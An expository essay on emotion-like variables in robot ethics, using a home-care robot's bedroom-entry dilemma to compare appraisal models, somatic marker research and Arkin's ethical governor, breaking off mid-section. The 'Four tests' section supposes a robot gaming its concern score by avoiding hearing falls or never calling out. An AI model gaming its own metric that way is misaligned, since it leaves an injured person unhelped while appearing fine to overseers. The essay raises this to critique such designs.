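# Explicit emotion variables in machine ethics: do they make rule-breaking safer or more brittle?

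## What is an affect variable, and why let one decide when a machine breaks a rule?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act acceptably towards people. Many designs use rules that state what the machine must and must not do. Some add an affect variable, a stored number that represents an emotion-like state, such as guilt, empathy or concern, and changes what the machine does. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything, since a robot can store a guilt value of 0.4 just as it stores a battery level.

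Designers write a machine's rules in advance, and the machine eventually meets a situation in which following a rule does more harm than breaking it. A rule deviation is an action that a standing rule forbids, or the omission of one that it requires. Some researchers hope that a number that rises with the stakes can identify the deviations worth making, or restrain a machine where its rules are too loose. But the machine might then break a rule whenever the number is high enough, regardless of what raised it.

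### A fall behind a closed door

Suppose a home-care robot looks after an elderly woman who lives alone, and a rule forbids it to enter her bedroom without her permission. It hears a heavy thud behind the closed bedroom door. She may have dropped a suitcase, or she may be on the floor with a broken hip.

Suppose the designer has given the robot a variable called concern. Something has to raise it, and that is the work of appraisal: judging an event against one's goals and standards, which in psychology's appraisal theories is what produces an emotion. In the robot, appraisal is a piece of code that turns "thud, then silence" into an amount to add. The variable also has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest values it may take (here 0 and 1), and a decay, the rate at which it returns to its resting value when nothing happens. A threshold is the value at which the variable changes what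 the robot or its monitor does. With one update a minute, the whole thing fits on a line:

concern now = 0.9 × concern a minute ago + whatever appraisal adds, cut off at 0 and 1

Suppose the thud adds 0.5 to concern, an unanswered call adds 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. These values are invented, but a real designer would have to invent some too. If the robot calls the woman's name one minute after the thud and hears nothing, concern is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75, which is above the threshold. If it finishes the laundry first and calls after five minutes, concern has decayed to about 0.30, and the unanswered call raises it only to 0.60. Five minutes of silence after a fall is more worrying than one minute, yet the robot that waited longer has the lower concern value. The decay causes this, even though nobody wrote a rule to that effect.

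The variable in this example is hand-specified, meaning that a designer wrote it as rules, formulas and constants, unlike the emotion-like states that form inside language models during training. The designer still has to choose among four distinct ways concern could affect the bedroom rule.

An affect variable might be allowed only to remove options. After walking in on the resident undressed, for example, a robot might register some guilt and lose a few permissions, such as opening the door a crack to speak through it. In this restrict-only design, the variable never permits an action that the rules forbid, so no amount of guilt or concern would let the robot into a bedroom it was forbidden to enter. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's guilt variable for armed robots works this way. In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) complained that it restricts the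 robot only after the harm is done.

In a permitting design, the variable can suspend a rule. Once concern passes 0.7, the ban on entering lapses and the robot goes in. Whether it enters therefore depends on the threshold and on the appraisal that sets the level of concern.

Concern could instead be one of several factors the robot weighs. Suppose the robot enters when twice its concern exceeds the harm to the woman's privacy. If that harm is at its ordinary level of 1.2, the robot enters once concern passes 0.6. If she has a guest and the harm is 1.8, concern must pass 0.9. There is still a threshold, but it depends on the other factors, so someone watching only concern could not tell where it is.

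The most modest use of an affect variable is to alert a supervisor, leaving the rule unchanged. When the variable reaches 0.7, the robot messages the carer on duty, who can telephone the woman, listen through the robot's microphone and grant or refuse permission to enter. A person still makes the decision, but how well this works depends on how quickly the carer responds.

### Emotion as an interruption

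*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) made an early argument that a thinking system needs something like emotion. The paper was about people, and it assumed that the human nervous system does roughly one thing at a time, working down a hierarchy of goals. Critics of the computer simulations of the day had objected that human thinking serves many motives at once and always involves some feeling. Simon could account for multiple motives without a special mechanism for emotion, because a serial system can queue its goals or test each possible action against several criteria, as chess programs already did.

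Deadlines are harder to handle with a queue, because every new goal has to wait its turn and some goals cannot wait. So the system needs a process that checks for urgent goals almost continuously during its current task and can interrupt that task. Simon identified this interrupt with much of what people call emotional behaviour. His account of needs such as hunger and thirst describes something very close to an affect variable. It has a drive level that rises with the hours of deprivation and a threshold at which the need becomes urgent and takes over.

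The robot in the hall clearly needs an interrupt, or it will finish the laundry before responding to the thud. The interrupt gets it to the door, but Simon's mechanism only settles what a system attends to next, not which rules it may then break. The mechanism can also fail. Simon noted that a stimulus that is both intense and persistent can keep interrupting the response it set off, so that no organised response gets under way. A robot that restarted its emergency routine at every groan would have this fault. One of Simon's examples of a working interrupt was EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and broke off whenever a new syllable appeared, without using any variable named after an emotion.

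Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Simon's idea in a thought experiment. The proposed machine stores an emotional tag with every event it remembers. When a new situation resembles an old one, it reuses the old tag, combines it with signals from its present needs, and uses the result to bias its choice of action. The machine therefore doesn't have to predict how each option would turn out, and Borotschnig states that it need not feel anything. The drawback, in the bedroom case, is that a robot whose last three thuds were dropped books would react to a fourth with very little alarm, whatever had caused it.

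### The patients who knew better

The best-known evidence that people decide badly without emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) described a patient, E.V.R., with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets. His intellect, memory and problem-solving were intact, and he solved spoken ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people did. But in his own life he repeatedly made decisions against his interests and did not learn from the results.

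To detect this in a laboratory, the team built what became the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B earn $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten from C or D earn $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Players know none of this in advance and cannot keep an exact tally. The 44 healthy players gradually came to favour C and D. E.V.R. and the patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B, and E.V.R. did no better when he tried again a day, a month or six months later. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain injury in general was not the cause.

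Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that signals from the body, or the brain's model of them, tag each option as promising or dangerous, which narrows the options before slower reasoning begins. Later Iowa experiments measured players' sweating, a common sign of arousal. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and patients did not. Half of the patients in one experiment worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues found severely impaired social behaviour but normal basic cognitive abilities in two adults with prefrontal damage from before the age of 16 months.

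Affect appeals to designers of moral machines because a robot programmed with rules might be like these patients, who could state the right answer but did not act on it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compared such robots to psychopaths. He argued that if morality depends on emotions, and robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, then designers can at most make robots follow rules, and that these "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency.

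Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, cites studies in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral violations, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. A robot could similarly treat "do not enter the bedroom" and "do not leave an injured person alone" as the same kind of rule. It is less obvious that the robot needs emotion to tell them apart, since a designer could rank the second rule above the first. Nerantzi also notes that psychopaths and AI systems lack emotions for different reasons, since psychopaths are sentient people who fail to feel certain emotions, while nobody has shown that AI systems can feel anything. Storing a number that represents an emotion does not show that they can. Coeckelbergh's own proposal was for robots that learn to create the appearance of emotion, because people also judge one another's morality by appearances,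 and a concern variable hidden in memory does not create that appearance.

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) object to rules on more practical grounds. Laws like those in Asimov's robot stories assume that the robot fully understands the rules and their consequences and always perceives its situation correctly. Balkenius and colleagues propose that a robot should instead learn right and wrong from its own internal needs and from other agents' reactions. Its emotional state consists of four numbers, for hope, fear, frustration and relief. Adding hope and relief and subtracting fear and frustration gives a single score for how good or bad things are. This makes the robot less dependent on a perfect rulebook. It helps much less with errors of perception, because a robot that mistakes a person's fall for a dropped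 suitcase will get its fear value wrong as well as its choice of rule.

### How well the evidence holds up

The gambling-task results support somatic markers less strongly than their fame suggests. Dunn and colleagues concluded that players can work out the pattern of rewards more easily than the Iowa group assumed, that the data on their sweating can be interpreted in several ways, and that few experiments show that bodily feedback causes good choices.

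The first point led to a long dispute. The Iowa group had asked players open-ended questions and found that they began choosing good decks before they could explain why. Maia and McClelland thought those questions too vague. In 2004 they used a more detailed questionnaire, which *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes, and argued that players learn enough about the decks early on not to need an unconscious emotional signal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this experiment had included no patients and had not measured skin responses. That reply was fair at the time, but Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, later tracked both knowledge and skin responses in the same players. They found that learning followed knowledge, not any difference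 in bodily response between good and bad decks.

The patients' failure may also have a simpler explanation. The large losses in one of the bad decks don't appear until fairly late, so players first learn to like it and must then change their minds. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that people with ventromedial damage are poor at that kind of reversal, which could account for their scores. The effect also did not carry over well to another game. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, reports three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which players pumped up a balloon on a screen for points and lost them if it burst. Players sweated more after a burst, but how much they were sweating was not associated with whether they pumped again.

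E.V.R.'s troubles were real, but it remains open whether missing bodily signals caused them. It also matters which version of the hypothesis is being tested. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, Colombetti separates the claim that people need bodily states to reach any decision from the narrower claim that such states help them anticipate long-term outcomes. A designer borrowing from Damasio probably wants the narrower claim, which describes a quick warning about where an option leads, but neither claim covers when such a warning should override a rule.

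### From human emotion to a number in a machine

Even if every one of those experiments had supported Damasio, they would have shown only that people need emotion to act well, not that a robot needs a variable named after an emotion.

An objection to Damasio helps to explain why. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticises the order of events in the hypothesis: the brain evaluates what has happened, the body responds, the person feels the response, and the feeling then contributes to the decision. The evaluation comes first, so going through the body looks like a detour. The robot's concern variable is a similar detour. Appraisal code has already registered the thud and the silence by the time it writes 0.75 into memory, and a rule could have used them directly: "if you hear a fall and get no answer within a minute, go in". The variable is still useful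 because it keeps a running total across many small events and gives a person one place to look, but renaming it "fall risk" would not change the robot's behaviour.

In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012), Matthias Scheutz has a sceptic ask why anyone would call an operating system "stressed out" because it has too many users and may refuse new connections until it recovers. Scheutz answers by distinguishing a state that has its own component from one that only shows in behaviour. Two robots can both follow a wall and look alike to an observer. One has a wall-following component that measures the distance to the wall and corrects it. The other has a part that drives forward and a part that turns away from obstacles, and the two together produce wall-following. An engineer who wants a lamp to light up during wall-following can easily wire it to the first robot's component, but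 has a much harder job with the second robot. This is a good argument for an explicit, readable state, which could warn an operator that the system is entering trouble, but a weaker argument for calling that state an emotion.

Scheutz's main subject was the affect dilemma, which is that there are moral reasons both for and against building robots with emotions. People expect robots with human-like behaviour to respond to feelings. An elderly patient who winces as a robot lifts her from bed may take its blank manner for indifference and come to some harm as a result. But a robot that responds properly may ultimately need emotions of its own, and then it could suffer. Scheutz favoured building such robots as the lesser evil, partly because quick rules will miss situations their designers never foresaw, where a general sense of how well or badly things are going might help. Yet he also wrote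 that affect is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical decisions. A machine with emotions could still decide by reasoning alone, and a machine that followed its emotions could go wrong, because not every emotional evaluation is a good one. The point about sufficiency applies to a concern variable with four constants, though the worry about suffering hardly does.

Another argument for using affect does not require the machine to have any. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, discuss utility functions, the formulas a machine uses to score its possible actions. A formula that considers only the final state gives the same score to a robot that was invited into a bedroom and one that forced the door. People judge the two differently because they also consider who acted, how, and how they themselves feel about it. Aliman and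 Kester argue that a formula without such parameters will miss moral differences that people notice, and that an attacker could exploit the gap. They therefore want the formula to include the act, the state before it and the person judging. The affect in their proposal belongs to that person, so it supports modelling the resident's distress at an intrusion, but not giving the robot a variable for its own guilt or concern.

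Some neuroscientists would find a single emotion variable far too little. Luiz Pessoa, in an essay that Bownds (2017) quotes, objects to adding an emotion module to an otherwise complete architecture and wants emotion and cognition integrated throughout. If Pessoa is right about intelligence, a concern variable is a poor copy of emotion. It may still be the better design for a machine that people have to supervise, because a supervisor would have no single place to check for an influence spread through the whole system.

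### Four tests for the variable

Scheutz proposed testing whether affect is useful by building agents with and without it, giving them the same tasks, and measuring both their performance and the resources the mechanism requires. He expected mixed results. When a variable influences whether a machine breaks a rule, performance is not the only concern. Four questions apply to any such design, whatever the variable is called.

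A carer who knows that the concern variable is at 0.65 and the threshold is 0.7 should be able to predict what the robot will do after the next unanswered call. In the weighted design, she would also need to know the value assigned to the loss of privacy.

To understand and correct the number, the carer has to be able to find out that it came from a thud and a silence, as well as see 0.75 on a screen. If the neighbour made the thud, she needs a way to lower the concern value before the robot acts.

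An affect variable may not behave sensibly at its limits. At its maximum it is saturated, meaning that further events no longer change it, so a scream after two heavy falls may add nothing. When concern is zero, a formula that multiplies by it can cancel every other consideration. A design is brittle if it works within the expected range but fails abruptly at or beyond its edges, and testing on ordinary evenings will not reveal this.

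An agent could game the number, improving it without improving the conduct it was meant to track. Suppose a learning robot is rewarded for keeping its concern low. It could do so by helping the woman up after a fall, but also by staying in the kitchen with the tap running, where its microphones can't pick up a thud, or by never calling her name, because an unanswered call would raise its concern.

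## How do appraisal models turn events into numbers, and do the numbers match people?

The amounts that the home-care robot's appraisal code added to its concern were not based on any theory or measurement. A designer who wants better ones usually turns to appraisal theory, most often the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. They published it in 1988 and updated it in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (2022). *There and Back Again* (Gratch and Marsella, 2022), a chapter in the new edition, attributes the model's influence on computer science to its specific rules for reasoning about emotions, which gave programmers a clear path to follow.

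### Events, actions and objects

OCC sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to the consequence of an event, an action or an object. *A formal model of emotion triggers* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2011) translates the theory into logic and illustrates each kind of reaction. Someone who wins the lottery feels joy because the consequence is desirable given her goals. Someone who saves a child from drowning feels pride because the action is praiseworthy by her standards. Someone loves an old car because its features appeal to her tastes. Further distinctions, such as whether the person acting was oneself or somebody else, bring the total to 22 types of emotion.

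Some types are compounds. Remorse is distress at an event plus shame at one's own part in it, while anger is distress plus reproach for someone else's part. None of the 22 types is called guilt, so a designer who wants a guilt variable has to build it from shame or remorse, both of which require an action that fell short of a standard. The robot outside the bedroom should respect the woman's privacy, but it also should not leave an injured person alone. OCC allows a single action to be both praiseworthy and blameworthy, so the designer still has to decide how much each of these standards counts.

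The designer also has to decide whose actions count as the robot's own. In OCC, a mother can feel proud of her son's achievements because she can regard the two of them as one unit. If the designer treats the robot and the carer on duty as such a unit, the robot could register shame when the carer is slow to answer a message.

In OCC, hope and fear concern things "in prospect", which covers both future events and events that may already have happened. A person can hope for sun tomorrow, or hope that a parcel she posted last week has arrived. Steunebrink and colleagues note that several formal versions of the theory, including an earlier one of their own, covered only one of these meanings. The thud is like the parcel, because the woman has either fallen or not and the robot doesn't know which. If the robot could fear only future events, it could not fear that she had fallen.

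### Potential minus threshold

Once the conditions for an emotion hold, OCC gives it a potential, which is a weighted sum of variables such as desirability, likelihood and effort. It then subtracts a threshold:

intensity = potential − threshold, or zero if the threshold is higher

If the thud gives the robot's fear a potential of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, the fear has an intensity of 0.3. According to OCC, a good mood may raise the thresholds of negative emotions, so after a pleasant morning the threshold might be 0.4 and the same thud would produce a fear of only 0.1. *Formalization of the Theory and Additional Issues* (2022), another chapter of the new edition, describes the threshold as sensitive to context.

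In an earlier paper, *A Formal Model of Emotions*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer found that OCC lists the variables behind each emotion but does not explain how to calculate the quantities a program needs. It implies that thresholds depend on mood but gives no values for them. It also provides a starting intensity without specifying how that intensity changes afterwards.

Steunebrink and colleagues filled the last gap with a curve shaped like an upside-down S. The intensity stays high at first, drops quickly around its half-life, and reaches zero after two half-lives. The home-care robot's concern followed a different curve, with a half-life of about 6.6 minutes, and the robot that finished the laundry before calling stayed in the hall. With the S-shaped curve, the same half-life and the default fall-off speed they suggest, about 0.41 of the thud's 0.5 would remain after the laundry. The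 unanswered call would add 0.3 and bring concern to about 0.71, just over the threshold of 0.7, so the robot would go in. Steunebrink and colleagues offered the curve as a reasonable default and did not derive it from measurements of people.

Even OCC's plainer remarks about intensity need extra assumptions. In OCC, hope for an outcome and fear that it will not happen should add up to a constant. To get this, Steunebrink and colleagues had to give likelihood the same weight in both emotions and make the two thresholds equal and opposite. Unless both thresholds are zero, one is negative, and subtracting it adds intensity that nothing in the situation produced.

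Elliott and Siegle (1993), in *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States*, used OCC as a guide but proposed their own set of intensity variables. A table from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, allows hope only when a good event has a likelihood above 0.5. Under that rule, a robot that estimated a 40% chance of the woman being unhurt would have no hope, while the well-known program EMA would give it some.

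### EMA and the pigeon

Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, explain their program with an accident in their laboratory, when a pigeon flew in through the window while they were filming two actors. One actor went through several reactions within 2.6 seconds. She looked surprised, then afraid, and stepped back, raising an umbrella to hit the bird. Then she lowered it, covered her mouth, and moved forward, smiling and worried about the pigeon. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is always fast, and that the delays in such sequences come from the perception and reasoning that supply it with information. Some psychologists instead explain these sequences by proposing both fast and slow kinds of appraisal.

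EMA, short for Emotion and Adaptation, starts from a "causal interpretation", a working record of what has happened, what is true now and what might follow. Each action has preconditions and effects, with probabilities for the effects and values for the outcomes. In the pigeon example, raising the umbrella makes it possible to strike, striking has an 80% chance of stopping the bird, and injury has a negative value for the actor.

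The program then appraises every item in this record. For each one that matters to somebody, it stores whether the item is desirable, how likely it is, whether it was expected, who caused it, and whether the agent or anyone else could change it. It then uses a short table to match these patterns to emotion names. An undesirable outcome is labelled fear if it is not yet certain and sadness if it is. An outcome that the agent caused and that is undesirable for someone else is labelled guilt. Marsella and Gratch describe the names as mainly a convenience, because the underlying pattern of values determines what the program does next.

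EMA defines guilt in terms of harm, without the standards that OCC uses to define shame. If the robot enters the bedroom against the rule and the woman stays asleep and unharmed, an OCC-based variable should register shame, but EMA would have no harm to compute guilt from. If the robot wakes her by vacuuming the hall at a permitted hour, EMA could register guilt although the robot broke no rule. A designer who wants a variable that tracks rule deviations therefore needs something closer to OCC's shame.

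EMA also has a mood, which lets one event affect the response to another. For each emotion, the program adds up the intensities of all the items with that label, converts the total to a mood value between 0 and 1, and adds this value back to each item's intensity. Among the items the program has just used, the one with the highest adjusted intensity determines the response. If an event gives equal grounds for hope and fear, mood determines which one guides the response. After a morning of dealing with smoke alarms, a robot might therefore attend to the danger behind the bedroom door, whereas on a quiet day it might attend to the good chance that nothing is wrong.

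The response to an emotion is called coping, and it acts on whatever produced the emotion. If the agent has some control over a bad outcome, the program gives priority to planning, acting or asking someone else to act. After harming someone, the agent may make amends by reversing the harm. When it has little control, it can give up a goal or change its own beliefs. In wishful thinking, it lowers the probability it assigns to a bad outcome. It can also shift responsibility to another agent who had a part in the event. EMA models people, who do all of these things. In the home-care robot, wishful thinking or shifting responsibility would reduce fear or guilt while leaving the woman on the floor.

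In reappraisal, an action or a changed belief alters the causal interpretation, which in turn changes the appraisals. Once the actor has raised her umbrella, she has some control over the pigeon, so the threat to her shrinks and the threat to the pigeon becomes more prominent.

The 2009 version assumes that the agent knows everything about the past and present, and allows uncertainty only about the future and about other agents' intentions. This is a limitation in the bedroom case, because the robot in the hall is uncertain about the present. Its designer would have to replace the question "is she hurt?" with a prediction, such as "if I open the door, will I find her hurt?"

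### Several emotions at once

EMA keeps many separate appraisals and acts on the strongest, but other programs store and combine emotions differently. FAtiMA grew out of FearNot!, a virtual drama about bullying for schoolchildren, and stays close to OCC. An author gives each character a threshold and a decay rate for every type of emotion, so a timid character can have a low threshold for fear and take a long time to calm down.

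WASABI, which Christian Becker-Asano developed for virtual humans, represents an agent's emotional state as a point in a three-dimensional space of pleasure, arousal and dominance. Events push the state away from rest, and simulated springs pull it back. Emotions such as fear and anger correspond to locations in this space. A pleasant event can therefore move the state away from fear, even if the frightening situation has not changed.

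*EEGS* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2020) describes an "Ethical Emotion Generation System" for social robots. The system records who did what to whom and when, and computes several appraisal variables in parallel. The agent's mood and personality determine how strongly each variable contributes to each emotion. An event can therefore produce several conflicting emotions, which the system has to reduce to one before they influence a decision. Earlier systems chose the strongest emotion or blended them, whereas EEGS chooses using ethical standards it develops through interactions with others.

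These choices would affect what the robot does at the bedroom door. Suppose its fear for the woman is 0.6 and its guilt about intruding is 0.5. If the robot acts only on the stronger emotion, the guilt has no effect. If it blends the two, the result is a moderately unpleasant state that doesn't favour either entering or staying out. EEGS would use its ethical standards to choose the emotion, so the emotion could not supply an independent reason to override those standards. Its initial judgement of whether an event is good or bad also depends on scores that Ojha and colleagues collected from people for specific scenarios.

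### The bedroom door in four formulas

Suppose the robot puts the chance that the woman is hurt at 2% before the thud, 30% after it and 45% after the unanswered call. Her safety has a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009) sorts the formulas that existing programs use to calculate an emotion's intensity into a few families, which can be applied to the robot's fear.

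The expected-utility family, which includes EMA and FearNot!, multiplies the value at stake by the probability of losing it. The expectation-change family multiplies the value by the latest change in that probability. A threshold formula gives no fear until the chance of a good outcome drops below about one half, and then uses the expected-utility calculation. The additive family, which includes the programs FLAME and Cathexis, adds value and probability. With the simplest constants, these formulas give the following values for the robot's fear.

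| Formula | Before the thud | After the thud | After the unanswered call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Expectation change | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Suppose the robot goes in when its fear exceeds 0.3. It then goes in after the unanswered call under the expected-utility formula, stays in the hall under the expectation-change and threshold formulas, and goes in before anything has happened under the additive formula. A sensible designer would pick a different cut-off for each formula, but no cut-off helps with expectation change, because the fear it calculates falls as the woman's situation looks worse. The designer would have to add a running total, as in the robot's original concern variable.

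Calculating guilt requires another constant. EMA's definition of guilt sets no condition on likelihood, so a designer could apply it to an action the robot is only considering. Suppose anticipated guilt is the harm to the woman, multiplied by its probability and by the robot's share of responsibility. Leaving her injured on the floor is a harm of 0.8, and the robot's share is 0.4 because it did not cause the fall. Intruding on her when she is fine is a harm of 0.3, and the robot's share is 1 because the intrusion would be entirely its doing.

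guilt from staying out = 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.144

guilt from going in = 0.3 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.165

A robot that chooses the option with less anticipated guilt stays in the hall. If the designer raises the robot's share of the responsibility from 0.4 to 0.5, the guilt from staying in the hall becomes 0.18 and the robot goes in. The choice switches at a share of about 0.46. The woman's condition, the probabilities and the robot's fear value (0.36) are the same in both versions.

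That constant represents how much blame an agent deserves for harm it didn't cause but failed to prevent. This is a moral question that psychology cannot settle. Marsella and Gratch base blame on who carried out the action, along with intention, foreknowledge and coercion. On a narrow reading, a robot that does nothing has carried out no action, so its share of the blame is zero and its guilt would always favour doing nothing.

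### Battleship for money

Designers can at least check the fear formulas against people. Gratch and colleagues recruited 107 adults in Los Angeles to play the board game Battleship for up to $10, and analysed the results of 101 of them. Each player's opponent secretly worked for the researchers, watched the player's board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses, so the researchers could decide who won.

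Players rated their fear, joy, sadness, anger and hope from 0 to 100 at the start, when one side had become likely to win, and at the end. They also rated their chance of winning and how much they cared about winning. The set-up changed their expectations as intended. On average, players gave themselves a 55% chance at the start, 76% when they were winning and 27% when they were losing. To vary the stakes, the $10 was presented to some players as a possible gain and to others as a possible loss, but this made almost no difference.

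The researchers then divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and tested how well each formula fitted the groups' average emotions. They used r², which is 1 for a perfect fit, and counted anything above 0.7 as good.

| Formula | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Additive | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

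Expectation change did worse than guessing the average every time. FLAME's formula also fitted poorly, as did the older one by the psychologist Donald Price and colleagues that had inspired it. For hope, the older formula takes the square root of value times probability, multiplies it by 1.7 and subtracts 0.7 times the value. FLAME kept the subtraction but left value out of the square root. With a probability of 0.5, raising the value of a goal from 0.2 to 0.8 increases hope from about 0.40 to 0.52 in the older formula, but reduces it from about 1.06 to 0.64 in FLAME. The published papers on FLAME were unclear about whether it added or multiplied its variables, so Gratch and colleagues had to ask its author.

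This is good evidence that fear rises with both the value at stake and the chance of losing it, and that the two combine more like a product than a sum, but it is weaker evidence for any particular set of constants. There were four groups and five stages of the game, so each formula had to match only 20 averages per emotion, and the expected-utility version had four adjustable numbers. A formula that closely fits group averages may still fail to predict one person's fear. The team included the creators of EMA, one of only two programs in the survey whose formulas agreed with the results.

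The best constants also differed between emotions, so a designer who used one emotion's constants for another would get quite different behaviour from the same events. Fear was almost proportional to the chance of losing, but sadness grew with roughly the cube of that chance. If a player's chance of losing rose from 45% to 73%, the variable part of sadness would more than quadruple. This steep curve resembles a threshold formula, in which sadness appears only once a loss is certain. Gratch and colleagues could not tell the two apart, because players may also have been sad about each ship they lost along the way.

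Expectation change may be worth testing again in other settings. Earlier experiments found that it predicted elation and disappointment well when people learned the result of a gamble in one step. Battleship unfolds gradually, so it is unclear which earlier moment to measure the change from. A robot may need to handle both kinds of event within a minute, since the thud is more like the gamble and the silence afterwards is more like Battleship.

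### The missing measurements of guilt

The Battleship players did not rate guilt, and losing a board game would not have been a good way to make them feel it. The robot's fear calculation therefore has some experimental support, but its guilt calculation uses a form taken from the fear calculation. An earlier comparison with people's reports of imagined situations led Marsella and Gratch to change EMA's rule for anger, which now depends on whether the agent has control. Human data can therefore improve these tables, but researchers have to collect it for the specific emotion being modeled.

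Designers could try to avoid the problem by letting a language model do the appraisal. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested four models on 432 short stories about people who had agreed to cooperate and could then betray each other. The stories were set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship, and varied in what each person chose, whether the outcome seemed fair and who was responsible. The models had to pick the main character's most likely emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief.

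The best model, Gemma 7B, chose the expected emotion 57.9% of the time, and the worst, Llama 3.1, 52.0%. Random guessing would score about 17%. The expected answers came from appraisal theory, supported by earlier human studies of the same dilemma, so the scores measure agreement with the theory rather than directly with new human ratings. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and three are small, so newer models may do much better.

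The pattern of errors is more useful to a designer than the scores. The models relied heavily on fairness, and some gave high anger ratings whenever a story mentioned unfairness, regardless of what had happened. Who was responsible had little effect on their ratings. Guilt was not one of the six options, but it depends on that information. A model that recognised a bad outcome without tracking who caused it would give the robot a reasonable fear value but an unreliable guilt value.

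### What a designer can borrow

Appraisal models give programmers a reusable structure. OCC and EMA both separate the facts of a situation from what those facts mean for an agent's goals, and record who was responsible. This structure helps even if nobody trusts the constants, because a designer can see that guilt went up because the robot was judged to have caused harm, and can correct that judgement if the neighbour caused it.

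This has been enough to build believable characters for games and training exercises, where an emotion only has to look right to the audience. Scott Neal Reilly built his EM program for interactive entertainment and did not claim that its intensities matched those of real people. A character can sulk slightly too long without doing harm, but a difference of a few hundredths in guilt determined whether the home-care robot stayed in the hall or went in.

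After decades of work, designers still have no agreed formula or set of constants to copy. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* attributes this partly to psychological theories that are not detailed enough for a computer model, which makes it hard to tell whether a program has implemented its theory correctly. Constants chosen for one setting may also fail in another. In *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, Gratch, Cheng and Marsella say that appraisal theory makes the strong claim that different situations produce the same emotions if and only if people appraise them in the same way. Even if that is true, it helps a robot only if the robot appraises the new setting correctly.

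Research has also concentrated on what causes emotions. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella noted that there had been far less work on how emotions affect thinking and behaviour, possibly because the psychology of those effects is less clearly defined. A designer who has calculated a guilt value of 0.18 can find several theories of how guilt arises, but much less guidance on what a machine should do with that value.

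## What happens when simulated guilt can only restrict a machine?

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed that a machine's guilt value should cause it to lose weapons. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a report to the US Army Research Office, describes a design with four parts. One part builds ethical limits into the behaviours that propose an action. The ethical governor then blocks any proposed attack that breaks the rules. The ethical adaptor uses guilt to restrict the robot after something has gone wrong, and a responsibility advisor tells the people in charge what they are answerable for. Arkin hoped that such robots might act more humanely than soldiers do under extreme stress.

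### A second opinion before every shot

The governor sits between the part of the robot that chooses an action and the weapons that carry it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and with obligations drawn from the rules of engagement alone. The robot may attack only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires the attack. Finally, the governor searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to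 destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best combination would do too much harm for the target's importance, the robot does not fire.

In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. Its controller attacks any enemy it can identify, so it orders a strike. The governor blocks the strike because a cemetery counts as a protected cultural site, and reports the reason to the commander. The team based the scenario loosely on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

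The governor contains no affect variable. If its rules and its model of the world were perfect, the robot would have little need for simulated guilt.

### Guilt as a prediction error

Arkin and Patrick Ulam introduced the adaptor in *An ethical adaptor* (2009) to deal with the governor's mistakes. After each attack, the robot compares the civilian harm it predicted with the harm that it or people on the ground observe. Guilt rises if the observed harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, and criticism from an operator can raise it too.

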